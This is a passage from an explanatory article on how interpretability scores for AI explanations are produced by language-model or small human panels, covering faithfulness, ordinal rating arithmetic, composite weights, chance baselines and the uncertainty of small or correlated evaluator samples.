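# Simulated and small-panel evaluators of AI explanations: do interpretability scores measure understanding?

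## What an interpretability score claims

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that develops ways to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Its methods produce explanations such as a ranking of the most influential factors, a heatmap over a scan, or a few sentences of plain text. To show that an explanation works, researchers often report an interpretability score, a single number for how well people can understand a system or its explanations. Some scores come from a small panel of human evaluators, often 3 to 20 experts, colleagues or students. Others come from simulated evaluators, which are programs (today usually prompted language models) that answer in place of people.

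In a hypothetical case, a lender uses an AI system to accept or refuse loan applications and attaches a short written explanation to each decision. The developers pick 20 decisions and ask five simulated evaluators to rate how understandable each one is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The 100 ratings average 4.35, which is 87% of the maximum, and the developers report that the system is 87% interpretable.

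The score summarizes how a program answered one question about 20 short texts. No applicants took part, so a reader can conclude hardly anything from it about an applicant the lender has just refused. Conclusions about someone who has to read one of those texts and act on it require further evidence, and which evidence depends on what "interpretable" means.

Published scores can look much like this one. In *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography*, a 2026 article on the early detection of an eye disease, two senior specialists gave 20 AI-generated reports an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. *LungCraft* (Kodipyaka, Suganya and Johnson, 2026) reports an "Interpretability Index" from two reviewers, on a scale from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (fully interpretable). In *MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a language model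 gives each patient-facing explanation of a medical report 0, 1 or 2 points, and the paper reports the percentage of explanations with at least 1 point and the percentage with 2. Those explanations concern medical reports rather than an AI system's decisions, and although the paper defines interpretability as being understandable to lay users, the wording of the three grades is mostly about factual accuracy.

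### Four things a score may be about

The task model is the AI system whose decisions need explaining. In the invented case, it is the program that accepts or refuses loan applications. Suppose it refuses a woman who earns 2,400 a month, pays 1,100 a month towards existing debts and opened her account eight months ago. She receives a one-sentence explanation: "Your repayments take up too much of your income."

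The first question is whether the explanation is true of the task model, a property called faithfulness. If the program relied on the age of the account and made little use of the repayments, the explanation is unfaithful, however well it reads. Engineers can investigate this without showing the explanation to anyone, for instance by changing the repayment figure and checking whether the decision changes.

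A rating from 1 to 5 measures perceived understanding, or how well someone says they understand. The applicant may find the sentence perfectly clear and give it a 5. When a program fills in the rating for her, it is at best estimating what she would have said.

Tested comprehension is how well someone answers questions about the task model that have right and wrong answers. One test is forward simulation, in which the applicant sees a new application and predicts what the program will decide. Another is counterfactual simulation, in which she predicts whether the program would still refuse her own application if the repayments were halved. Researchers get the correct answers for both tests by running the task model, so her confidence doesn't affect her score.

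The fourth possibility is that the explanation leads to better decisions. For example, the refused applicant changes the right thing and gets the loan next year, or a loan officer notices that the refusal rested on a typing error. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) defines a measure for the applicant's case. For each person, it multiplies whether she follows the recommended action (1 if she does, 0 if not) by the benefit that results if she does, then averages the products over people and systems. Advice that everybody likes and follows therefore scores zero if it does not change the outcome, as does sound advice that nobody follows.

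With the unfaithful sentence above, the applicant could rate her understanding at 5, get the counterfactual question wrong, and spend a year paying off debts that had little to do with the refusal. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) allow for this case in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, noting that an explanation may leave a false impression of understanding. A printout of every weight in the program, by contrast, would be completely faithful, but nearly everyone would fail a test on it. Even a language model's ratings can separate readability from insight. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), the language model's marks were highest for clarity and among the lowest for transparency, meaning how far an explanation reveals the logic of the task model.

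Researchers who run user studies distinguish between saying that one understands and showing it, but they rarely measure both. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and sorted them by what they measured: trust, usability, joint performance of person and machine, and understanding, which it split into subjective and objective. Its overview lists 22 papers under subjective understanding and 25 under objective understanding, with only nine in both lists. Only studies that measure both can show whether the people who say they understand also pass a test of it.

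A score's name is a poor guide to which of these it measures. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) defines an "agent interpretability score" as the share of test questions about a statistical model that a language model answers correctly. This is a comprehension test taken by a program, and the statistical model is also meant to be read by a program. Besides their index, Kodipyaka and colleagues report an 83.5% overlap between their heatmaps and radiologists' tumour outlines as another measure of interpretability. This overlap is the fraction of the outlined area that the heatmap covers. It doesn't test anyone's understanding, and a heatmap that highlighted the entire scan would score 100%.

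### Three levels of evaluation

Most later work on evaluating explanations refers back to a scheme in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, so their definition includes a person. Their scheme has three levels, which differ in whether people take part and in how close their task is to the real one.

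In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, real users do the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors with a diagnosis, doctors make diagnoses with it, and researchers measure the result, such as whether the doctors spot more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shortened version of the task if domain experts carry it out. They want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task.

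Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Lay participants can stand in for specialists, which makes the pool larger and the study cheaper. In one experiment of this type, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. In another, called forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the output. Counterfactual tasks also belong here, though Doshi-Velez and Kim's version works backwards from the output. Participants see a refusal and say what would have to change to turn it into an acceptance.

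The last level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of factors an explanation mentions, and uses it to optimise or compare explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks what it should. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

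Simulated evaluators arrived after this scheme. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's criterion, the 87% belongs on the functionally-grounded level, next to counts of factors and depths of decision trees, because no people took part in the evaluation. It is easy to mistake for a human-grounded result, since a human participant could have filled in the same questionnaire and written similar answers. As with the other functionally-grounded measures, somebody has to have checked the proxy against people first. A language model may well be a better proxy than a count of factors, since it has learned from a great deal of human writing. That is a reason to expect the check to go well, but the check is still needed.

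### Why researchers use substitutes

The reasons are mostly practical. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that even simple experiments with people require time, money and approval from ethics boards, which may be more than a machine-learning group can manage. Kenny and colleagues add that such studies are hard to scale up and reproduce. A language model can rate 20 explanations within minutes and repeat the task the next day for a revised version of the system. Experts are the hardest evaluators to find, particularly experts who did not help build the system they are judging. In the article on corneal disease, the two specialists who rated the reports had also supplied the correct diagnoses against which the authors measured the system.

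These obstacles show in the literature, where most papers on explainable AI do not test their explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database. The titles or abstracts of 253 suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those papers, or 0.7% of the total, contained one. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that ran a user study without mentioning it in the title or abstract. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five tested with users.

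Human evaluations can also be weak tests. Suh and colleagues found several studies with only two or three domain experts, and many in which participants in effect just answered yes or no to whether they thought the method was explainable. The alternative to a simulated evaluator is therefore often a very small panel or no evaluation at all, and rarely a careful experiment, which is a fair argument for using one. Kenny and colleagues, who tested language models as stand-ins for study participants, want them to complement user studies, not replace them. They also care mainly about whether a model ranks several explanations as people would, and much less about the raw values. The 87% is a raw value for one system, with nothing to compare it to.

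### What would connect the score to a user

Three terms from measurement theory help describe what is missing. Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if the evaluators, items or occasion changed. Validity is the degree to which the score measures what it is claimed to measure. A criterion is the outcome that the score should predict and is checked against. For the lender, this might be the share of refused applicants who can correctly say what would have changed the decision.

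Papers tend to report agreement between raters and treat it as evidence that a score measures understanding. The two corneal specialists agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum). This is good evidence that they judged alike, but kappa would be just as high if both had found the reports clear and both had misunderstood them. Another medical article, *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition*, is more explicit about what remains untested. It rates diagnostic programs for children's diseases from 0 to 1 and gives its top label, "highly interpretable", to anything from 0.85 upwards. Fifteen experts judged the items on the scale to be relevant, and the raters agreed well with one another. The article then states that nobody has yet verified the scale's structural validity, that is, whether its parts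 relate to one another in the way the total score assumes, or whether other institutions would get the same results. Testing whether doctors understand the highly rated programs better would be a further step.

For the lender's 87% to say something about the refused applicant, an inference has to run through several stages:

simulated rating → human rating → tested comprehension → use in a real decision

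The first arrow requires that people like the applicant would give roughly the same ratings as the program. Researchers can test this by showing such people the same explanations and comparing the ratings. In *RouterInterp* (2026), a language model and two human annotators labelled the same 150 examples to score descriptions of what the parts of a large network specialise in. The paper concludes that the model is a reliable proxy for human judgments of interpretability. But in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and language models gave the same rank only to the baseline condition. Both studies compare the models only with people's judgments.

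Testing the second arrow requires people who both rate an explanation and take a test on it. Testing the third requires comparing test results with what people do when the decision is their own, with their own money at stake and no time limit. Buschmeier and colleagues give a reason to doubt that test performance automatically carries over to such decisions. They distinguish comprehension ("knowing that") from enabledness ("knowing how"), each of which can be shallow or deep. The applicant may know that her repayments counted against her, and pass a test on it, without knowing which debts to pay off first or how much she needs to pay off.

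Good evidence for one arrow cannot make up for missing evidence for the next, and moderately good evidence for two arrows in a row may not show that the first measure predicts the last. Suppose simulated ratings correlate with human ratings at 0.7, and human ratings correlate with test results at 0.7, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. Simulated ratings might still not predict test results. If two of the correlations are *a* and *b*, the third can lie anywhere between *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)), which for 0.7 and 0.7 is from −0.02 to 1. It could be near zero if the program reproduces the part of the human ratings that reflects pleasant wording but misses the part that predicts test results.

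An evaluation can skip stages, but it still needs evidence from real people at least once. The lender could compare the simulated ratings directly with what refused applicants go on to do. If the ratings predicted that well, it would matter little whether they also matched anyone's stated opinion. A program that takes the comprehension test itself, as in *Agentic-imodels*, bypasses ratings, but using its results to draw conclusions about applicants would require evidence that they find the same questions easy and the same questions hard as the program does.

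## How ratings become a percentage

The lender's developers have 100 ratings: fifty 5s, thirty-eight 4s, nine 3s and three 2s. They divided the mean by the maximum of 5 to get 87%. Other ways of converting the same ratings to a percentage are just as easy to defend.

| Calculation | The lender's ratings | If every rating were 1 | If every rating were 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean divided by the maximum | 4.35 / 5 = 87% | 20% | 60% |
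| Mean rescaled so that 1 counts as zero | (4.35 − 1) / 4 = 84% | 0% | 50% |
| Share of 4s and 5s | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of 5s | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Under the developers' formula, the lowest possible score is 20%, because the scale starts at 1. A system would get this score if the simulated evaluators found every explanation "not at all" understandable, and 60% if they gave every explanation a neutral 3. The minimum also depends on the number of answer options, from 33% on a three-point scale to 14% on a seven-point scale. Subtracting 1 from both the average rating and the top of the scale before dividing makes the minimum 0% on any of these scales, and lowers the lender's score to 84%.

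The two shares are easier to interpret because each is a proportion of the ratings. Half of the ratings were 5s, which means "completely" understandable on the lender's scale. Including the 4s raises the share to 88% but removes the distinction between a 4 and a 5. Someone who reads only "87% interpretable" cannot tell how the number was calculated and could easily mistake it for a share of ratings.

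### Whether ratings can be averaged

Both formulas that use the mean treat ratings as quantities, like lengths or weights. But a rating scale is ordinal, meaning its answers have an order but no fixed distance between them. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same information as 1 to 5. With those labels, the lender's ratings average 27.27 out of 41, or 67%. Averaging the usual labels assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso suggest that people may move readily from 3 to 4 and keep 5 for something exceptional.

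Assuming that the steps between ratings are equal can change the result of a comparison. Suppose one version of the lender's explanations receives only 4s, while another receives equal numbers of 3s and 5s. Both average 4. But the second version is better on average if the step from 4 to 5 is larger than the step from 3 to 4, and worse if it is smaller.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that treating ordinal answers as evenly spaced can create false differences, hide real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging over several questions did not solve these problems. A blog post about the article, with the same title (2018), gives an example using ratings of two films. The standard analysis and an ordinal one gave strong but opposite results, and the ordinal one fitted the ratings much better.

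Averaging has defenders, however. In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, Norman objects to reviewers who reject standard tests because the data come from rating scales. According to *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, a short guide for medical educators, Norman used real and simulated data to show that such tests are generally robust. The guide also reports a more cautious view, that the tests are acceptable if each group has at least 5 to 10 observations and the data are close to normally distributed. In *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions*, Fayers (2011) agrees with most of Norman's argument but adds that the tests are robust mainly against false positives. Ignoring the shape of the data can still make a test much more likely to miss a real difference.

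This defence gives little support to the 87% figure. Half of the lender's ratings are at the top of the scale, which is far from a normal distribution. The lender also asked only one question about each decision. Syiem and Velloso report that researchers largely agree that single questions should not be treated this way, though they still disagree about scales that add up several questions. More importantly, Norman defends tests of whether groups differ, and even if those tests are sound, they don't give "87% of the maximum" a meaning for a single system.

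Many researchers treat ratings as evenly spaced without discussing it. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers with user studies from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction. Of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data, 319 assumed even spacing, including 154 of a kind that researchers often choose to make fewer assumptions.

Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models, which estimate the spacing of the answers from the data. These models assume that an evaluator has an underlying impression that can take any value, and that a series of cutpoints divides this range into the available answers. If τₖ is the cutpoint above answer *k*, and *F* gives the share of impressions below any point, then:

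P(rating = *k*) = *F*(τₖ) − *F*(τₖ₋₁)

In the lender's data, 3% of ratings are 2 or lower, 12% are 3 or lower, and 50% are 4 or lower. On a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the corresponding cutpoints are −1.88, −1.17 and 0. The answer 4 therefore covers a stretch about 1.7 times as wide as the answer 3. Nobody gave a 1, so the data cannot locate the boundary between 1 and 2. (Real software estimates the cutpoints together with any differences between groups, but the principle is the same.)

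Suppose the developers rewrite the explanations and every impression improves by half a standard deviation. The model then predicts that 69% of ratings will be 5s, and the developers' percentage rises from 87% to 93%. A second improvement of the same size raises it only to 96%, because most ratings are already at the maximum.

An ordinal model is most useful for comparing versions or systems, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with software for fitting one. The model's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so it cannot measure how interpretable one system is in absolute terms. For a single system and a single question, the developers could publish the number of 5s, 4s, 3s and 2s, which would let readers calculate any of the percentages above.

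### Scores made of several parts

Some interpretability scores combine several measures, and then the authors also have to decide how much each part counts. Ge, Yao and Du (2025), in *Medical priority fusion*, report an "80% interpretability score" for a program that screens prenatal blood tests for chromosomal abnormalities. The score has four parts:

| Part | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
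| Simplicity of the program's decision rules | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| Certainty of its probability estimates | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.195 |
| Match between the factors it uses and known medical risk factors | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| Ratings of its explanations by 15 specialists | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| Total | | | 0.805 |

Only the last part depends on what readers thought of the explanations. The total would have been about 66% if the specialists' part had been zero and about 86% if it had been perfect. The second part rewards certainty, so a program with maximum certainty every time would get full marks on it without explaining anything. The specialists' mean rating was 3.8 out of 5. That is 0.76 when divided by 5, or 0.70 when the lowest rating, 1, counts as zero, but the score uses 0.75.

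Ge and colleagues attribute their weights to surveys of physicians. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) scores how closely each piece of evidence matches an AI system's answer, using default weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The paper describes these weights as encoding a prior, an assumption made in advance about which signals matter most, and states that a score of 0.70 does not mean that a source contributed 70% of the answer. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) also uses weights, defining interpretability in healthcare as a weighted sum of four measures. One measure reflects the model's size and structure, and another reflects whether the factors behind a prediction are those that clinical experts would expect.

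Leaving the weights out is still a choice, because a score without weights gives every part the same weight, as *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) notes. It is better to report the score under several sets of weights. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) combines a language model's performance on its task with the faithfulness of its explanations, and gives performance a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for performance and 0.4 for faithfulness, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, both get 0.65. With a performance weight of 0.25, B scores higher (0.725 to 0.525), and with 0.75, A does (0.775 to 0.575).

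A system's score can also depend on which other systems it is compared with. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the comparison becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Adding one very poor system can therefore raise the scores of the others. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano et al. (2026) rated explanation methods from 1 to 5 on a set of properties, weighted the properties by their importance in the European Union's AI law, and combined the ratings into a compliance score between 0 and 1. They state that these scores, too, are meaningful only relative to the methods they evaluated, so a score of 0.87 would not mean that a method meets 87% of the law.

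Adding parts together also lets a strength make up for a serious weakness. If the lender's explanations got full marks for clarity and none for faithfulness, a plain average would still give them 50%. Multiplying the parts gives zero, which seems right for a clear explanation of reasons that the program did not use. Radmehr, Shved and colleagues (2025) multiplied marks in *ClickSight*, which tested a language model that describes students' learning strategies from records of their clicks. Experts checked whether each description was complete, correct, backed by evidence and comprehensible. One version averaged 0.87, 0.67, 0.19 and 0.85 on these criteria. The plain mean is about 0.65, but the overall score was 0.15, because Radmehr and colleagues multiplied the marks for each strategy, averaged the products, and then multiplied that average by the mark for comprehensibility.

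### Percentages of different things

Even when the arithmetic is clear, two percentages may count different things. For the lender, "87%" could describe any of the following:

| What the percentage counts | What 87% would mean |
|---|---|
| The scale | The mean rating was 87% of the highest possible rating |
| People | 87 of 100 applicants said that they understood |
| Decisions | 87 of 100 explanations met a stated standard |
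| Correct predictions | Applicants predicted the program's output correctly 87 times out of 100 |
| Features found in a text | The explanations contained 87% of the items on a checklist |

Converting one of these into another requires more data. Suppose the lender requires all five evaluators to give a decision at least 4. Twelve of the ratings are below 4. If they fell on twelve different decisions, only 8 of the 20 decisions would meet the standard, or 40%. If they fell on just three decisions, 17 would meet it, or 85%. The mean is 4.35 in both cases, but it matters greatly to the refused applicants whether three or twelve explanations are unclear.

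Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, report two of these kinds of number. Participants read explanations of a program that predicts heart disease and rated how well they understood it. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that "strongly disagree" became 0 and "strongly agree" became 1. Participants also marked which patient characteristics mattered to the program, and the error score is the share of characteristics they marked wrongly. For the most complex explanations, the mean rating was 0.74 and the mean error 0.30. That error means participants marked 70% of the characteristics correctly on average, which is not the same as understanding 70% of the explanation. Nor can the 70% be compared directly with the 0.74, which is a position on a scale of agreement. Across the explanations tested,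 ratings and errors did not vary together.

A percentage based on text features can look like a measure of understanding even when no reader took part. *Enhancing Clinical Decision-Making* (Chen, Albarqawi and Chen, 2025) compares two programs that predict whether intensive-care patients will die and how long they will stay. One uses a single language model, while the other uses several, which separately handle laboratory results, vital signs and clinical notes. Over eight runs, the programs' transparency scores averaged 86.21% for the single model and 85.50% for the group.

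Chen and colleagues obtained this score by analysing the text of the explanations for key features under three headings. Explainability includes whether the text identifies important factors and gives clear reasoning. Interpretability includes the reasoning process, the complexity of the text and the discussion of alternative scenarios. Traceability covers documentation of data sources, data transformations and the path to the decision. They combine the three into an overall score but give no formula or weights, and they report no human readers.

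Such a checklist can help find explanations that leave out something important, but an explanation can also score higher because of wording that has little to do with how the program works. "Your repayments take up too much of your income" names a factor but no data source or alternative. If the lender added "according to your credit file" and "we would have accepted you with repayments of 700", the explanation would probably score higher whether or not the additions were true. The transparency score also doesn't measure how well the programs predict. The group of models predicted deaths with 59% accuracy and the single model with 56%. Always answering "died" would have been right about 51% of the time in that sample.

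### Guessing and the no-explanation baseline

Scores from comprehension tests have a clearer unit, the share of correct answers, but they still need a zero point. If applicants predict whether the program will accept or refuse an application, they will be right about half the time by tossing a coin, so 70% correct is only about 20 percentage points above chance.

The usual correction assumes that a person knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Let *g* be the share she knows and *k* the number of answer choices. Her expected share of correct answers is then *p* = *g* + (1 − *g*)/*k*, and solving for *g* gives:

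*g* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

With two choices, 70% correct becomes (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 40%. With four choices, it becomes 60%. Chen and colleagues' group of models was 59% accurate where chance was 50%, which becomes 18%.

The model behind the correction is crude, because people often have partial knowledge and a misleading explanation can make them score below chance, which makes the corrected score negative. Random guessing may also be the wrong comparison. If the lender's program refuses 70% of applications, someone who always answers "refused" gets 70% of a representative test right without reading any explanation. A balanced test, with equal numbers of acceptances and refusals, avoids this problem.

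A no-explanation baseline also takes account of what people already know. Most applicants expect high debts to count against them and will predict some refusals correctly for that reason alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, subtract this from the result in a measure called explanation utility:

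explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

People should predict outputs for new cases, because they could otherwise repeat outputs they have already seen. If applicants predict 70% of outputs correctly with the lender's explanations and 62% without them, the utility is 8 percentage points. If another system's explanations raise accuracy from 50% to 70%, their utility is 20 points. A negative utility means people did worse with the explanations.

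When people already predict 95% of the outputs correctly, even a perfect explanation can add only 5 points, so low utility may reflect an easy program. With two choices, correcting both results for guessing doubles the difference from 8 points to 16, so researchers have to state whether they made the correction. Equal gains can also represent different amounts of learning. Syiem and Velloso note that one extra point on a test represents the same increase in understanding everywhere only if all questions are equally difficult for everyone.

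The developers could also set a baseline for ratings by asking the same simulated evaluators to rate a letter that says only "Your application did not meet our criteria". If that letter averaged 80%, the explanations would account for little of the 87%.

### What a percentage needs

A threshold cannot replace a baseline. Ge and colleagues call 75% the minimum score for clinical use in one place and apply a 70% limit in another, and their score of 80% passes both. Barez and colleagues warn that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration against data. For the lender, calibration would mean finding out how well applicants do at different scores before calling any score good enough.

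Readers can interpret a percentage only if the report states its unit, zero point, population, task and baseline. The 87% is a share of the highest possible rating, and the lowest possible result is 20%, not zero. Five simulated evaluators rated 20 explanations, and there is no baseline.

The developers could instead recruit 400 refused applicants and show them all the same decisions, with a random half of the applicants also seeing explanations. Each applicant would then predict the program's output for new applications, half of which it accepts. The developers could report that applicants who saw the explanations predicted 70% of outputs correctly, compared with 62% for those who saw only the decisions and 50% for guessing. If the report also gave a confidence interval for the 8-point difference, the lender could judge whether a rewritten explanation helps these applicants more than the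 old one did.

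## Small panels, repeated model answers and the uncertainty of a score

A panel's score depends partly on who took part and which decisions they saw. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built explanations for a program that schedules hospital nurses. They surveyed 12 people about two examples, one explaining why a nurse had a particular Saturday off and the other why a different nurse did not get a day shift, but did not test their comprehension. For each example, 75% of participants said the explanation made sense. Ten of the 12 rated their understanding of the second explanation at 4 or 5 out of 5, yet five of the 12 said it gave too little information to understand the program's behaviour.

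In *AgentSense*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked ten experts in urban sensing (collecting data about a city through people and vehicles moving around it) to rate explanations from 0 to 5. The experts scored clarity, relevance, consistency with what the program did, usefulness and level of detail. The authors' own system came first on nearly all five. The authors do not report how many explanations each expert rated, how they recruited the experts or how closely the experts agreed, so readers cannot judge whether another ten experts would have ranked the systems in the same order.

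In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a dialogue system that explains programs for classifying text, and checked its explanations with forward simulation. Four of the paper's authors and two students each predicted a program's output for nine texts. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 95% depending on the type of explanation. But six people with nine texts each make only 54 predictions, so a single prediction can change one of these percentages by about 2 points or more. Feldhus and colleagues also did not report how accurately the same six people predicted outputs without explanations.

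### What 9 out of 12 can show

In Merhout and Inclezan's survey, 75% means 9 people out of 12. A Wilson interval shows which shares in a wider population are reasonably compatible with that result. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of people and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 9 out of 12, this gives an interval of 47% to 91% (0.69 ± 0.22). The explanations might make immediate sense to fewer than half of all readers, or to nine in ten. If 75 out of 100 people had said yes, the interval would run from 66% to 82%.

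The more familiar method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small panels. If all 12 people had said yes, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would start at 76%. None of the 12 people answered "No" about the Howard explanation, and the Wilson interval for that result runs from 0% to 24%.

Even the Wilson interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the 12 people, whom Merhout and Inclezan do not describe, were a random sample of the relevant readers. It also applies to only one explanation at a time. The 75% for Zelda and the 75% for Howard came from the same 12 people, so they cannot be combined as if 24 people had been surveyed.

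### Why 100 ratings are not 100 observations

The lender's 100 ratings have the same problem on a larger scale. Five evaluators each rated explanations of the same 20 decisions, so a lenient evaluator raises 20 ratings and an unusually clear explanation raises five.

If *n* answers each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For independent answers it would be σ²/*n*. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average:

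effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of independent answers equals *n* when *r* = 0 and 1 when *r* = 1, however large *n* is. For values of *r* in between, it stays below 1/*r*. A hundred answers correlated at 0.6 carry as much information as about 1.7 independent ones (100/60.4), and five carry as much as about 1.5.

In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), eighteen clinicians compared short checklists from the paper's method with scores from a rival method on four medical tasks. In 85% of the 72 pooled judgments, the clinicians said that the checklist better matched the reasoning of clinical guidelines. The reported 95% interval, 76% to 92%, treats the 72 judgments as independent.

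Having several answers from each clinician seems to add little uncertainty here. If the answers were independent, about 52% of clinicians would have answered the same way on all four tasks (0.85⁴ + 0.15⁴), and 61% did. If answers from the same clinician correlate at 0.2, each set of four is equivalent to 2.5 independent answers, and the whole survey to 45. The Wilson interval then runs from 72% to 93%, which still shows a clear preference. The survey is weaker evidence about other checklists, because all 18 clinicians saw the same four pairs.

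For the lender, evaluators and decisions both matter. Suppose 30% of the variance in the ratings comes from differences between decisions, 30% from how lenient each evaluator is, and 40% from everything else. As a fraction of the variance of one rating, the variance of the average is:

0.30/20 + 0.30/5 + 0.40/100 = 0.079

These 100 ratings provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. If we ignore the fact that they are grouped by evaluator, the interval for the lender's score is 84% to 90%. Accounting for the grouping widens it to 79% to 95%, and a more exact method would widen it further because there are only five evaluators. Having each evaluator rate 200 decisions instead of 20 would barely narrow the interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from differences between evaluators.

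### More answers from the same model

Developers can easily add simulated evaluators, but five of them may be one language model run five times, perhaps with slightly different instructions. Suppose 60% of the variance in language models' ratings of an explanation comes from which model does the rating, and 40% from chance variation between runs. Ratings from the same model then correlate at 0.6, and the developers learn little more from a hundred runs of one model than from five about how other models would rate the explanation.

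More runs estimate a model's own average rating more precisely, but they don't show whether people would give the same average. Say the model's ratings average 4.35 with a standard deviation of 0.8, while refused applicants would give the same explanation an average of 3.9. Ten runs give an interval from about 3.85 to 4.85, which is wide enough to include the applicants' average. A thousand runs narrow the interval to between 4.30 and 4.40, which excludes the applicants' average, but the bias is still 0.45. Checking that a model's average has settled is sensible, but removing the bias requires ratings from people.

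Using different models adds less independent evidence than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the majority label. From the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.39, Kohli calculated that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes and that any number of similar models would be worth at most 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, applied the same calculation to 21 combinations of models and instructions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that choose the better of two responses.

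| Study | Simulated evaluators | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading commercial models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three commercial models came from different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so giving new instructions to a model already in use added little. Hossain and colleagues found a family effect on one dataset but not on another. When they added a copy of a model that differed only in its random training seed, the effective number rose by just 0.11.

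Effective size measures information lost to shared errors, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict accuracy. Their three commercial models reached 93% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed group of 11 with a much larger effective size reached 92%. All three studies used tasks with right answers, and ratings of explanations might be more or less correlated than answers to those tasks.

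Ignoring the correlation can still change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether the judges preferred one kind of response. On the worst-affected type of question, treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of sets, compared with 52% when each comparison counted as one observation. On mathematics questions, the two tests disagreed in this way at most 2% of the time.

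### Agreement between evaluators

Researchers usually summarize agreement with one of three coefficients. Cohen's kappa compares how often two evaluators agree, *pₒ*, with how often they would agree by chance, *pₑ*:

kappa = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Suppose two evaluators sort the lender's 20 explanations into clear and unclear. Both call 17 clear and one unclear, and each calls a different one of the remaining two clear. They agree on 90% of the explanations. But each calls 90% of them clear, so chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44. When nearly every rating is high, as in the lender's data, kappa can be modest even though the evaluators seldom disagree.

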